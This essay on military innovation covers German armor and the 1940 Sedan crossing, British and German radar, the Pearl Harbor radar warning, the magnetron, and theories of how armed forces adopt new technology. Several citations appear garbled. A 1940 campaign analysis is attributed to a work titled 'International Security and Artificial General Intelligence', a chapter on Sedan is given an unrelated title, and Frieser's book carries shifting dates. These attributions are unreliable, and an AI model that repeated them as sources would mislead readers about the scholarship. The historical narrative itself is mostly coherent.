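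French tanks had weaknesses that a comparison of guns and armor does not show. Most had a one-man turret, so the commander also had to load, aim and fire the gun. In the Panzer III and IV, three men in the turret shared this work. French commanders without radios could also lose touch with their units, and Weapons and Warfare describes them as quickly isolated and overwhelmed in fast tank battles.

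### Britain, France and Germany between the wars

British tanks first went into battle in September 1916. In 1927 the British Army assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force, which combined tanks, armored cars, motorized machine gunners, artillery and engineers. It did well in exercises against conventional troops, but the army broke it up the following year. Money was short, the empire needed infantry garrisons, and the older regiments competed for funds. Many British tank enthusiasts later favored formations with large numbers of tanks and few infantry. The army also split its tanks between slow, heavily armored ones to accompany infantry and faster, more lightly armored ones to operate on their own. Britain had invented the tank, as it had the aircraft carrier, but by May 1940 it had gained little military advantage from doing so.

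The French army had lost about 1.4 million men in the First World War and wanted to avoid such losses again, so it adopted the "methodical battle". Units moved from one phase line to the next on a strict timetable, according to Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat*. Artillery would conquer the ground, and infantry supported by tanks would occupy it. If the enemy broke through, French troops were to seal off the gap before they counterattacked. Tight control suited an army whose conscripts, from 1928, served only one year, because half-trained men would not have to improvise. But it was much riskier against an enemy who could move faster than French headquarters could issue orders.

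Domestic politics also held back French armor. Doughty traces the problem to a republican tradition that trusted citizen-soldiers to defend France and suspected professional armies of wanting to attack other countries or threaten the republic. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, called for six armored divisions manned by 100,000 professional volunteers. He also suggested that France might sometimes want to strike first. The Socialist leader Léon Blum thought such an army would endanger peace. De Gaulle probably hurt his own cause, because politicians argued about professional soldiers and hardly considered what large tank formations could do.

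When the French army created armored divisions, it trained them for the methodical battle. Weapons and Warfare describes a 1939 manual under which a tank division would operate much like an enlarged tank battalion, pursuing successive objectives under tight control. The cavalry's light mechanized divisions had more freedom, because the army expected them to fight in front of the main battle or on its flank.

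The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks and limited its army to 100,000 men. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army in the early 1920s, had his officers study the First World War closely, and they used the results to develop methods of mobile warfare. By the time Germany openly formed its first panzer divisions in 1935, many officers already had a use for them. The historian James Corum calls the new divisions a "natural evolution" from earlier methods. Heinz Guderian, their best-known advocate, was one of several officers who argued for armor in a lively debate.

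Germany defeated Poland in September 1939, but the German army was critical of its own performance. *The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988) summarizes the army's review, which supported the doctrine of mobile warfare but found that tanks and infantry cooperated poorly and that the infantry lacked the drive of 1914. The Panzer I and II were obsolete. Traffic control was so bad that Franz Halder, the chief of the General Staff, ordered a special staff set up for it. The army began turning its light divisions into panzer divisions. Because the motorized infantry divisions had proved cumbersome, it also took a regiment from each and used the men to give panzer divisions a fourth infantry battalion.

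Hitler wanted to attack in the West by late October 1939, but he postponed the offensive 29 times. The delay gave the army a winter to retrain, though repeated alerts and severe cold disrupted the work, and the results were uneven. In the 58th Infantry Division, 300 of 490 officers had no combat experience or had not trained since 1918. Most German soldiers still marched on foot. The ten panzer divisions, which were built around the tank, were only about 7 percent of the force that attacked in May, but Germany gave them the most important job.

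### Tanks, radios and freedom to decide

Combined arms means using different kinds of troops together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. A tank crew sees very little, cannot search a wood, and needs a bridge to cross a deep river. Infantry can cross in boats and clear the woods, but machine guns can stop them in the open. Artillery and aircraft force defenders to take cover, and engineers build the bridge. A panzer division put most of these troops under one commander and gave many of them vehicles so they could keep up with the tanks.

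German armored units also had to communicate while moving. Guderian had served in a telegraph battalion before the First World War, which shaped his ideas about warfare. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* argues that the German advantage in radios was not luck, since Guderian had deliberately arranged for tanks to carry them. Radios let German commanders direct their units while traveling near the front.

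Delegated command saved more time. Superiors told subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how, a practice later called *Auftragstaktik*. Suppose a gap in the enemy's line opens at noon and closes at four. If a report has to go up through three headquarters and an order has to come back down, and each of the six steps takes an hour, the order arrives at six. Radio shortens each step, but a battalion commander who can decide for himself skips most of them and might be through the gap by one.

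Historians may have made this system sound tidier than it was. *Au contact. French tactics in the Maginot Line advance posts* (Passmore, 2026) cites the historian Marco Sigg's argument that *Auftragstaktik* was often a cover for disobedience by generals such as Guderian and Erwin Rommel. Especially when disobedient generals win, their army can look much like one that encourages initiative. Passmore also shows that a 1936 revision of French regulations gave more room for initiative and maneuver, though it kept the methodical battle.

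### Crossing the Meuse at Sedan

The German plan depended on a deception. Strong forces attacked the Netherlands and northern Belgium. The attack, which HistoryNet compares to a matador's cloak, drew the Allies' best mobile troops north. Farther south, five panzer divisions under General Ewald von Kleist moved through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. Three of them, which formed Guderian's corps, headed for Sedan.

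On the first day, a single Belgian light infantry company at Bodange held up the 1st Panzer Division. The French did less to slow Guderian's corps before it reached the Meuse, and they had hardly more than two regiments along the stretch where it would cross. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* explains that French generals had neglected Sedan and worried more about a gap to the southeast that had no major natural obstacle.

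On 13 May German aircraft attacked the French positions for hours. They destroyed little, but the bombardment wore down the French 55th Division's will to fight. In the afternoon, infantry and assault engineers began crossing in rubber boats. In a chapter of Matthews (1998), *Challenging the United States Symmetrically and Asymmetrically*, Robert Doughty found that only one of the six main crossings succeeded at once, and that another got large numbers of men across after several attempts. Both were in the 1st Panzer Division's sector. The 2nd Panzer Division's crossings failed until men from the 1st cleared the far bank. Both of the 10th Panzer Division's crossings stalled too, but two squads, one led by an engineer sergeant, got over and established a small bridgehead against larger French forces.

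Lieutenant Colonel Hermann Balck's infantry regiment, part of the 1st Panzer Division, pushed inland. By the end of the day, the bridgehead was about three miles wide and four to six miles deep, according to War History Online's *The German Breakthrough at Sedan, May 1940*. No German tanks had crossed yet, but rumors of a tank crossing spread panic among French troops. Engineers finished one bridge during the night.

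The French had a chance to counterattack early on 14 May, while few German tanks were across the Meuse. Until the tanks arrived, an antitank company and a battalion of engineers led the German advance. But the French started late, and by then German tanks were coming over the bridge. Guderian soon turned most of his force west toward the Channel, leaving the rest to protect the bridgehead. The decision was bold because French reserves were approaching from the south.

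The next day, the 1st Panzer Division stalled because it had sent its tanks and infantry in different directions instead of using them together. At Chagny, a French rifle company with some horse cavalry and a few antitank guns turned back most of the division's tanks. The Germans broke through only after Balck's infantry won a hard fight at nearby La Horgne and threatened the defenders from behind.

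Cooperation between aircraft and ground troops was also imperfect. German planes killed two German commanders by mistake, and the French Second Army reported losing only two tanks to air attack. The Luftwaffe contributed more by protecting the crowded roads through the Ardennes and confusing French generals about where the main attack would come.

The German high command was nervous even as its troops were winning. Kleist had reported that all three of Guderian's divisions were across the Meuse, without mentioning how much two of them had struggled. On 17 May Halder wrote of Hitler in his diary, "Frightened by his own success, he is afraid to take any chance".

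### Was there a blitzkrieg?

Frieser (2022) argues in *Blitzkrieg-Legende* that German leaders expected a struggle lasting years, like the First World War, and planned the economy and the army accordingly. Frieser rejects the view, which many people drew from the speed of the victory, that Germany had planned a quick win, and calls the campaign "an operational act of desperation" to escape a bad strategic position. Doughty adds that writers in several countries had used words like "lightning" for modern warfare in the 1930s, but no theorist had linked the word "blitzkrieg" to a knockout blow by tanks and aircraft working closely together.

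The plan took months to settle. In the autumn of 1939, General Erich von Manstein proposed a major thrust through the Ardennes. Hitler had already asked about attacking there before he heard of the idea. In January 1940, a German officer carrying part of an earlier plan made a forced landing in Belgium, which led Hitler to delay the attack until spring. Halder then tested several options in war games and issued the final plan on 24 February. Rothbrust therefore gives much of the credit to Halder and ordinary staff work.

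The blitzkrieg model still holds despite these findings, because it never depended on a finished plan. Germany had the panzer divisions, the radios and the training even if nobody had combined them into a grand theory.

The infantry's large role in the victory is a harder problem for the model. In 1974 Doughty blamed the French defeat on a failure to mass armor, but by 1998 he argued that the Germans owed their success more to infantry than to tanks or aircraft. Passmore reports a similar shift among historians over recent decades. The German assault tactics dated from the First World War and owed little to the tank.

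But tanks let the Germans exploit a breakthrough faster than they could in the First World War. In the spring of 1918, German assault troops broke through the Allied lines but tired and outran their supplies before they could win a decisive victory. In 1940, infantry opened the gap at Sedan, and motorized forces reached the Channel a week later. Infantry on foot could not have moved fast enough to trap the Allied armies in Belgium.

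### How much is left for doctrine?

Ernest May, a historian of intelligence, argued in *Strange Victory* (2000) that the Allies lost mainly because they failed to anticipate the attack through the Ardennes. German planners had studied how slowly the French were likely to react, while French commanders made poor use of the intelligence they had. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the plan a huge gamble because the French and British could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had recognized it sooner and sent forces toward the Ardennes. Frieser (2013) also argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the German victory was not inevitable. A paper published by the French Ministry of Defence denies that French doctrine was responsible for the disaster at all.

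The battle of Gembloux supports these arguments. In central Belgium on 14 and 15 May, about 600 German tanks and their supporting infantry attacked French troops who had around 400 tanks. The French held their positions and inflicted heavy losses, but the German breakthrough at Sedan then made the whole Allied line in Belgium impossible to hold. Good, well-placed French units could therefore stop panzer divisions. If the Allies had put a few such units behind Sedan, the campaign might well have become the long struggle that the Germans expected.

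But poor deployment does not fully explain what happened after the crossing. The French sent nine more divisions, two of them armored, to the Sedan sector, but they were too late to destroy the bridgehead and never struck together with enough force. Doughty thinks losing even one day at the Meuse could have been disastrous for the Germans, though they would probably still have won, with much heavier losses.

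The deployment of Allied forces best explains why the Germans found a weak place to attack. Doctrine and training better explain why German units kept going after most of their crossings had failed, and why the French could not repair the damage in time. The French army might have survived its mistake about the Ardennes if it had reacted faster, or if the Germans had been slower to exploit it. The campaign supports the blitzkrieg model, but reorganization explains only part of the result.

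### How Germany lost its advantage

Germany lost 770 tanks in the campaign, not counting command vehicles, nearly a third of the number it had started with. The victory made German leaders overconfident. Doughty argues that they failed to examine the campaign rigorously and invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 expecting another easy win. Before the invasion, the army doubled the number of panzer divisions, largely by giving each one fewer tanks.

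The methods still worked at first when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Near Brody in western Ukraine, about 750 German tanks defeated a Soviet force with roughly 3,500 in the first days. The Soviet Union had broken up its large tank formations in 1939 and had only begun to rebuild them after France fell, so many of their crews and commanders were badly prepared. But the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all had protections that France lacked. The Soviet Union had enough territory and people to lose battles like this and keep fighting, Britain had the Channel, and the United States, which set up its own Armored Force in July 1940, had an ocean and plenty of time.

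In November 1942 Soviet tank forces broke through on both sides of Stalingrad and encircled a German army, much as the Germans had trapped the Allies in 1940. The same month, the British won at El Alamein with more tanks and better-prepared artillery. At Kursk, in July 1943, Soviet commanders knew roughly where the Germans would attack and built deep defenses there that the panzer divisions could not break through.

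Greenwood and Savage, in *Technology and the Nature of War*, attribute the reversal by 1943 partly to the Allies' greater resources and partly to their growing skill at combined arms. It is hard to say how much each contributed. In 1942 Soviet factories produced about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, and German factories roughly 6,000, so the Soviet army could keep fighting while it learned slowly and lost many tanks. But having more tanks had not been enough at Brody, which suggests that the learning mattered too.

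Germany responded partly by building better tanks. The Tiger and the Panther, which entered service in 1942 and 1943, had thicker armor and more powerful guns than most of the tanks they faced. Greenwood and Savage include them among the "wonder weapons" that Nazi leaders hoped would make up for failures of strategy and doctrine. Some of these weapons helped win local battles, but by then Germany's opponents had more of nearly everything and had learned how to use it.

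## Why did radar serve Britain better than Germany in 1940?

After France surrendered, Germany had to defeat the Royal Air Force (RAF) before it could invade Britain. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, failed to do this in the Battle of Britain, during which British radar gave ample warning of its attacks. Germany had radar too, and some of its sets were better than the British ones. But the RAF, unlike the Luftwaffe, had been learning since 1936 to turn radar reports into orders that reached fighter pilots in time to be useful.

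### What the sets could do

Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. The waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after a time *t* comes from an object *ct*/2 away. An aircraft 100 miles away returns an echo in about a thousandth of a second. Differences between the echoes at several antennas give the direction and, less reliably, the height.

Shorter waves give a sharper picture because they form a narrower beam, whose width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Chain Home, the line of early-warning stations on the British coast, used waves about 13 meters long, far too long for a narrow beam. Its stations instead transmitted across a wide arc of sky and estimated the direction of each echo, with errors of up to 12 degrees. At 60 miles, a 12-degree error misplaces an aircraft by nearly 13 miles.

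| | Chain Home | Freya | Würzburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and main use | Britain: early warning | Germany: early warning | Germany: aiming anti-aircraft guns |
| Wavelength | About 13 m | 2.4 m | About 50 cm |
| Range | About 100 miles | About 75 miles | Much shorter |
| Coverage | Fixed arc, facing the sea | All around | Wherever the crew pointed the dish |
| Height of aircraft | Rough | None | Precise |

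The Office of the Secretary of Defense study *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) rates Germany's prewar radar sets as more precise, rugged and versatile than any other country's, and describes Britain's Chain Home as obsolete by 1939. But Chain Home had the longer range and, unlike Germany's Freya, could estimate height, which a fighter pilot needed to know.

Britain and Germany developed the idea of radar independently. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* lists as a myth the belief that Germany saw radar's military value only after encountering British sets in 1940. The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had detected ships by radio in 1904, but shipping companies would not buy his device. Alan Beyerchen's comparative study, *From radio to radar* (1996), argues that such an invention succeeds only once laymen can imagine uses for it. By the early 1930s researchers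 in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were all working on radar, so it meets the first condition of the blitzkrieg model.

### From an echo to a fighter

The RAF's method of using radar is now called the Dowding system, after Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. Chain Home radar stations tracked aircraft over the sea but could not track them inland, so the Observer Corps, whose members watched the sky and reported by telephone, took over at the coast. Other stations located British fighters by their radio signals.

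The radar reports went to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London. Two stations often placed the same formation in different spots, so staff plotted every report on a large map, judged which belonged together, and gave each formation a single track number. Headquarters passed the tracks to the groups, each of which defended a large region. A group controller chose which squadrons to send, and a sector controller, one level below, guided them by radio. Each level received only what it needed, so a pilot might hear only a heading, a height and a rough position for the enemy.

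Zimmerman's *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) attributes Britain's success more to this handling of information than to radar itself. The radar stations produced "a huge amount of often inaccurate and contradictory data", which people had to interpret within minutes. Military software such as Maven now automates part of this work.

Suppose German bombers flying at 180 miles per hour, or three miles a minute, are heading for an airfield 30 miles inland.

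| Minutes after detection | Position of the bombers | What the defenders do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 miles from the coast | Radar stations telephone the filter room |
| 4 | 48 miles from the coast | The track reaches the group and sector maps |
| 6 | 42 miles from the coast | The group controller picks a squadron |
| 11 | 27 miles from the coast | The squadron is in the air |
| 20 | Crossing the coast | Observers take over the tracking while the fighters climb |
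| 24 | 12 miles inland | The fighters meet the bombers |
| 30 | Over the airfield | |

The Office of the Secretary of Defense gives four minutes as the best time for reporting, and the RAF expected a squadron at readiness to take off within five minutes. The other numbers are invented. If the reports had taken 14 minutes instead of four, the fighters would have been in position four minutes after the bombers reached the airfield.

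Before radar, fighters often flew patrols in the hope of finding the enemy. Air forces thought it normal for fighters to succeed on 30 percent of flights, and excellent if they did on 50 percent. During the Battle of Britain the RAF often managed more than 75 percent. A force that finds the enemy on 80 percent of its flights gets as many fights from 500 flights as it would from 1,000 at 40 percent.

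The system had serious faults. Heavy raids could overload the filter room, and observers saw little at night or through cloud. The commanders of the groups defending London and the Midlands also quarreled, and one repeatedly failed to protect the other's airfields.

### How the RAF built the system

Much of Britain's air defense organization was older than radar. After German bombers attacked London in 1917, General Edward Ashmore put the city's guns, fighters and observers under one command, with telephone lines to a central map. Alexander argues in *‘Despised and Neglected’?* that the RAF kept developing this system between the wars. In exercises in 1931, fighters intercepted 83 percent of daylight raids on London. In 1934, however, about 70 percent of the bombers reached the city without seeing a fighter, even after the defenders received details of the bombers' positions. The two exercises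 counted different things, so their results aren't directly comparable, but bombers were getting faster and the defenders badly needed earlier warning.

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether civilians or the RAF deserve the credit for Britain's air defense. Barry Posen argues that civilians forced air defense on an RAF that preferred bombing. Stephen Rosen thinks the RAF's own leaders had supported it since 1923. Alexander, an RAF officer, largely agrees with Rosen, and the exercises support that view of the organization. But the RAF had not solved the warning problem until civilian scientists provided a solution.

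In January 1935 a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard began looking for new defenses against bombers. The Air Ministry had asked a radio expert, Robert Watson-Watt, whether a radio "death ray" was possible. Watson-Watt disguised the question for his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, by asking how much radio energy it would take to warm eight pints of water from five kilometers away. Wilkins guessed the purpose and calculated that the weapon was impossible. But he remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing radio signals, and he suggested using the effect to detect bombers.

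UKSSDC's *1935* dates Watson-Watt's memo on radar to 12 February 1935 and a successful test to 26 February. Dowding, who then oversaw RAF research, immediately provided £12,300. In December the Treasury approved £60,000 for the first five stations.

Tizard was already worried about what the RAF would do with the warning. In the summer of 1936 he got it to start interception trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, which assumed radar would give 15 minutes' notice. Controllers first calculated courses slowly, with trigonometry and mechanical calculators. Tizard suggested a shortcut based on the straight line between the fighters and the bombers. If the bombers' course makes an angle *θ* with that line, the fighters fly at the same angle from their own end. The two courses then form the equal sides of an isosceles triangle, so fighters and bombers flying at the same speed reach the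 point where the courses meet at the same time. If they start *d* miles apart, each flies *d*/(2 cos *θ*) miles. For example, if *θ* is 60 degrees and they start 30 miles apart, each flies 30 miles.

A controller could judge the angle by eye and correct it whenever the bombers turned. By the end of 1936 the success rate was above 90 percent when the bombers' height was known and steady, and about 60 percent when they changed height. The trials cost very little compared with the radar chain, and before most of the stations existed, they showed the RAF what information controllers needed.

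Officers and scientists then worked on the procedures together. A group at the Bawdsey radar laboratory developed the filter room with the RAF from 1937, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. In 1938 Fighter Command practiced by secretly intercepting Dutch and German airliners on their way to Britain. During the 1939 exercises, scientists noticed that controllers often lost a raid as it passed from one section to the next, and recommended giving one officer the sole job of tracking it. This study of how forces operate became known as operational research. One such report, in January 1940, criticized the filter room's "appallingly low standards" a few months before the system's main test.

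The British Army is a useful comparison because it defended the same country against the same bombers. It had radar for its anti-aircraft guns, but the War Office did not want scientists' opinions on how to use it, and nobody had worked out how to connect the radar to the guns. Crews improvised links during the first month of the battle. In autumn 1940 the guns fired more than 6,000 shells for each aircraft they destroyed. By spring 1942, with better radar and better methods, that had fallen to 1,830. The early gun radar was also poor, so organization doesn't explain the whole improvement.

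### Did Germany need the same thing?

Germany planned for offensive war, so it put more effort into radio, including the tank radios that helped it win in France, than into radar. Britain's Chain Home radar network would have been little use to an army advancing across Europe or to bombers over England. Britain was biased toward defense, and its scientists concentrated on fighter defense and neglected the RAF's bombers. The difference in 1940 was therefore partly due to the two countries' different needs, and comparing them on radar alone makes Britain look better than it was.

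But Germany had to defend itself from the start of the war, and its radar had mixed results. On the war's second day, German radar detected British bombers approaching Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters were only taking off as the bombers left. The defenders did much better on 18 December 1939, when only 10 of 24 British bombers got home, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Even then, although a Freya radar had detected the bombers an hour from their target, fewer than half of the more than 100 German fighters sent up found them.

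Some of Germany's problems had nothing to do with offensive strategy. The navy developed the Freya radar and hid it from the Luftwaffe until July 1938. Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, was furious when he found out. The Luftwaffe then connected its radar stations to its ground observers' telephone network, which was too slow. Each air district defended its own targets, and there was no filter room to compare the reports. At night, observers sometimes reported German fighters as enemy aircraft, so controllers sent up more fighters, and the Germans shot at each other.

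The Luftwaffe also misunderstood what it was attacking in 1940. An intelligence report in July did not mention the British control system, and another in August suggested that the system would make the fighters less flexible. German bombers hit several radar stations, but the British repaired them quickly or brought in mobile sets, and Göring soon called off the attacks. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* attributes his decision to a failure to grasp how much the defense relied on the stations.

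Radar was only one reason Britain won the battle. British factories were building more aircraft than German factories, and the Luftwaffe switched to bombing London in September just as its raids on RAF bases were becoming dangerous. The RAF's organization also helped, since a less organized force would probably have lost many more fighters on the ground. The historian John Ferris goes further and calls the battle a walk-over for Britain's long-established air defenses, but that is hard to reconcile with the damage to the bases.

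Once British bombing became a serious threat, Germany built a radar-directed defense of its own. From 1941 Würzburg sets guided night fighters toward bombers, and in February 1942 the first German fighters carrying radar entered service. The British blinded these defenses in July 1943 by dropping strips of foil that produced false echoes, but the Germans adapted, and their night fighters had their most successful period that winter. Germany did not put its warning stations, guns and fighters under a single headquarters until February 1944. By the end of that year it had nearly caught up in radar technology, but it no longer had enough aircraft to carry the best sets.

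### The warning at Opana

On the morning of 7 December 1941, an American army radar at Opana, on Oahu, Hawaii, detected Japanese aircraft flying to attack Pearl Harbor. The aircraft were about an hour away, near the radar's maximum range of 150 miles. The operators telephoned the Army's information center and kept tracking the formation for almost 30 minutes.

The center was an American version of the filter room, but only two people were on duty. The senior one, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, had stood only one watch before. He knew that some American bombers were due that morning, assumed that the radar had found them, and did not pass on the warning. His mistake was understandable, because he had no equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and the Army had not set up approach lanes or a system for reporting aircraft movements.

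The radar at Opana gave about four times the warning that the Biggin Hill trials had assumed. But even if Tyler had called the fighter wing, its planes were on too low an alert to take off quickly, so better staffing at the center would not have been enough.

The US Navy did better within three months. It had already ordered radar plotting rooms for its carriers and opened schools that taught fighter controllers British procedures. In February 1942, radar on the carrier USS *Lexington* detected approaching Japanese bombers, and American fighters destroyed them well before they reached the ships. Unlike Tyler, the carrier's crew knew they were at war, but their radar was not a new generation of equipment.

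### A better device for an existing force

German bombers could still attack Britain almost freely at night. During a raid on Birmingham in November 1940, the RAF had 100 aircraft in the air and the Germans lost one bomber, in an accident. The control system could bring a fighter near a bomber, but the pilot could not see the bomber in the dark. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for each German aircraft it shot down. New inland radars and a better airborne radar then cut the figure to 47. The RAF had improved its equipment as well as its technique, and the changes worked within months because it already had controllers and telephone lines.

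Bournemouth University's *The Magnetron* explains that the airborne sets still used waves 1.5 meters long because nobody had a powerful source of shorter ones. In early 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham built one, the cavity magnetron, which was small enough to carry by hand and produced strong waves about 10 centimeters long. At that wavelength, a 70-centimeter dish, small enough for an aircraft's nose, gives a beam about 8 degrees wide. With 1.5-meter waves, the same beam would need a dish more than 10 meters across.

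Tizard took the magnetron to the United States in September 1940, and within weeks American scientists were planning a laboratory to exploit it. The laboratory produced 150 radar systems during the war. By early 1943 patrol aircraft were using the magnetron's shorter waves to find German submarines, whose warning receivers could not detect those wavelengths. That spring the Allies were losing 0.8 ships for each submarine they sank, compared with 10 after an earlier improvement in airborne radar. The magnetron was only partly responsible for the change, because codebreaking, searchlights and operational research also contributed.

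Like the atomic bomb, the magnetron went into forces that already had the aircraft, bases and trained crews to use it. It took longer than the bomb to have an effect because engineers had to design a new radar for each job and factories had to make thousands of them. In January 1939, Germany had stopped its own research on waves as short as those the magnetron produced. In February 1943, it recovered a British radar set containing a magnetron from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam, and within six months it had a copy ready to test.

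## What decides how much reorganization an invention needs?

Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Pentagon's office for comparing American and foreign military strength, wrote that technology only makes a military revolution possible. The revolution also requires new concepts of operation and, "in many cases, new military organizations", according to a memorandum quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The phrase "in many cases" leaves open which inventions need a new organization. The tank required a great deal of reorganization and the magnetron hardly any.

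### Money and organizational change

Horowitz (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that to adopt a military innovation, a country needs enough money to buy or build the technology and enough organizational capital, which is an armed force's capacity to change its doctrine, education and training. He calls the amount of money required the innovation's financial intensity. The more money or organizational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads.

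Nobody can observe organizational capital directly. Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* lists three things Horowitz measures instead: how broadly an armed force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has been since the country changed regime or lost a major war. A recent defeat should make change easier. By the last measure, the German army of 1935 was at most 17 years old and the French army about 64, which fits Germany's defeat of France in 1940. But the Soviet army was about as young as the German one, and it still broke up its large tank formations in 1939.

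In the theory, other countries start to respond at the "demonstration point", when the first user shows what the innovation can do, as the United States did with the bomb at Hiroshima. They can copy the innovation, try to counter it, ally with the country that has it, or stay neutral. Their choice depends partly on which combination of demands they face.

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Prediction | Horowitz's example |
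|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Few countries adopt it, and the leader keeps its advantage for a long time | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich countries pull away from poor ones, but the first user's lead over other rich countries is shorter | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | It spreads slowly, and newer, more flexible forces can overtake great powers | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | It spreads quickly and gives little lasting advantage | None of his main cases |

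Horowitz places battleships in the middle on both counts. Blitzkrieg is not one of his main cases, but in a passage quoted by JJ Sutherland, a management writer and former war correspondent, he uses it as an example of a relatively cheap innovation that disrupts the organization. He writes that such innovations "will spread haltingly". Great powers will spend enormous sums on weapons that let them keep working as before, but are much less willing to rethink how they fight.

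Most navies decided not to compete in carriers. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, far more countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles than to build their own. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons instead relied on an alliance with the United States. Nuclear programs have also become cheaper as knowledge has spread, and a country can pay for one gradually because even a crude bomb at the end gives it great power.

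Even a crude bomb is important, which explains why Horowitz says nuclear weapons need little organizational change. That is right for a country that wants only a few bombs, but the first fifteen years of American nuclear forces showed that a country needs more change if it wants to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack. His method may also underestimate the requirement. According to the Yale Review, he estimates the organizational capital an innovation needs from the organizational capital of its first user. The United States already had long-range bombers and years of practice at destroying cities when it first used the bomb, so his low estimate may reflect American capabilities in 1945 as much as the demands of the bomb itself.

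### Who makes an armed force change?

An armed force that can change may still not want to. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* point out that most armed forces go years without a reliable test of their methods. An agreed doctrine at least lets units work together when war suddenly begins, so commanders may prefer a poor one to none. The notes also cite Bernard Brodie's view that armed forces readily accept better weapons but have trouble seeing what those weapons mean for doctrine and organization.

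Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen disagree about who deserves credit for British air defense, and more generally about how armed forces change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen argues that armed forces rarely make large changes by themselves. Political leaders force them to change when a foreign threat becomes frightening enough, often with the help of unconventional officers. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen gives the main role to respected senior officers, who develop a new theory of how to win, turn it into specific tasks, and create a path to promotion for officers who are good at those tasks. This is slow in peacetime because young specialists take many years to reach senior rank.

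The German army fits Rosen's theory better in the 1920s, when Seeckt's officers developed mobile warfare without tanks, and Posen's better after 1933, when Hitler paid for rearmament. The two theories matter much less for the bomb. Groves needed Arnold's help to get B-29s, but no general had to accept that his branch was out of date.

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle studies force employment, his term for how armies use the weapons they have. He argues that modern firepower has been deadly since the First World War, and that attackers survive it by using cover, spreading out, suppressing the enemy's fire and moving in small independent units. Defenders need deep positions and reserves. Armies that master these skills lose relatively little to each new weapon, while armies that lack them lose more and more. German attackers broke through British lines in March 1918 with hardly any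 tanks, but in July 1944 a British attack with more than a thousand tanks failed to break through a deep German defense near Caen.

Biddle's theory fits Doughty's finding that infantry did most of the fighting at Sedan. It also suggests that an army that already knows how to fight this way has less to learn when a new weapon arrives. But it is a theory of conventional land battle and explains little about the atomic bomb, because a city cannot spread out or take cover.

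*The Technology Triad* (Sickler, 2021) applies one framework to both armor and nuclear weapons. Sickler, a US Army officer, separates equipment, doctrine and "martial knowledge", meaning what an armed force believes about how wars are fought. He uses Polish saber fencing to show how the three fit together. The fencers learned to slash, carried curved sabers that suited slashing, and expected their opponents to slash back. This worked well until they met French swordsmen who blocked and thrust. A straighter sword alone would not have saved them, because they would still have had the wrong habits and expectations.

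Sickler developed the framework from the US Army's experience with tanks before the Second World War and tested it on American nuclear weapons up to the end of the Vietnam War. After the First World War the US Army put its tanks under the infantry. Officers who thought infantry won wars saw the tank as a way to help infantry, so the army had to change its beliefs and doctrine before it could get much more out of tanks. In 1945, by contrast, the air force already believed in bombing cities and knew how to do it, so only its equipment had to change. Its beliefs became a problem later, when the Soviet Union could retaliate and American planners still wanted to win a nuclear war.

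This seems the most useful of these theories for comparing the bomb with the tank, because it explains why the same weapon can require little change at first and much more later. Its weakness is that martial knowledge is hard to measure, so a historian who knows that an army failed can nearly always find an outdated belief to blame.

### Electricity as a military technology

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) argues that research on military innovation has focused too much on particular weapons. It examines general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many different uses, and deliver their full benefits only when other technologies change around them. With electricity, for example, factory owners saved little energy when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

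Ding and Dafoe predict that such a technology will affect armed forces through many small improvements, and indirectly by making industry more productive. They expect the largest effects to take decades. They also expect it to favor countries with a strong civilian industry in that technology, because the civilian economy has most of the engineers, suppliers and practical experience.

Electricity fits the first prediction well. By the First World War, armed forces were using it for searchlights, telephones, radio, submarine propulsion and aiming ships' guns. People had expected something more dramatic, such as rays that would destroy whole armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

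Electricity was slow to change navies and factories. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of the British battle fleet could aim and fire its guns electrically from a central position. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a normal part of operations, partly because captains did not want officials on shore giving them orders at sea. In American factories, electric motors supplied under 5 percent of mechanical power in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919.

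The delays partly depend on what Ding and Dafoe count. They date the army's widespread use of electrically fired guns to the 1960s, when the United States bought 10,000 electric miniguns for the Vietnam War. But soldiers had little reason to want electric firing for most guns before then, so the late date is weak evidence that armies were slow to adopt electricity. The navy's delay with radio is much stronger evidence of slow adoption, because the equipment was available and useful.

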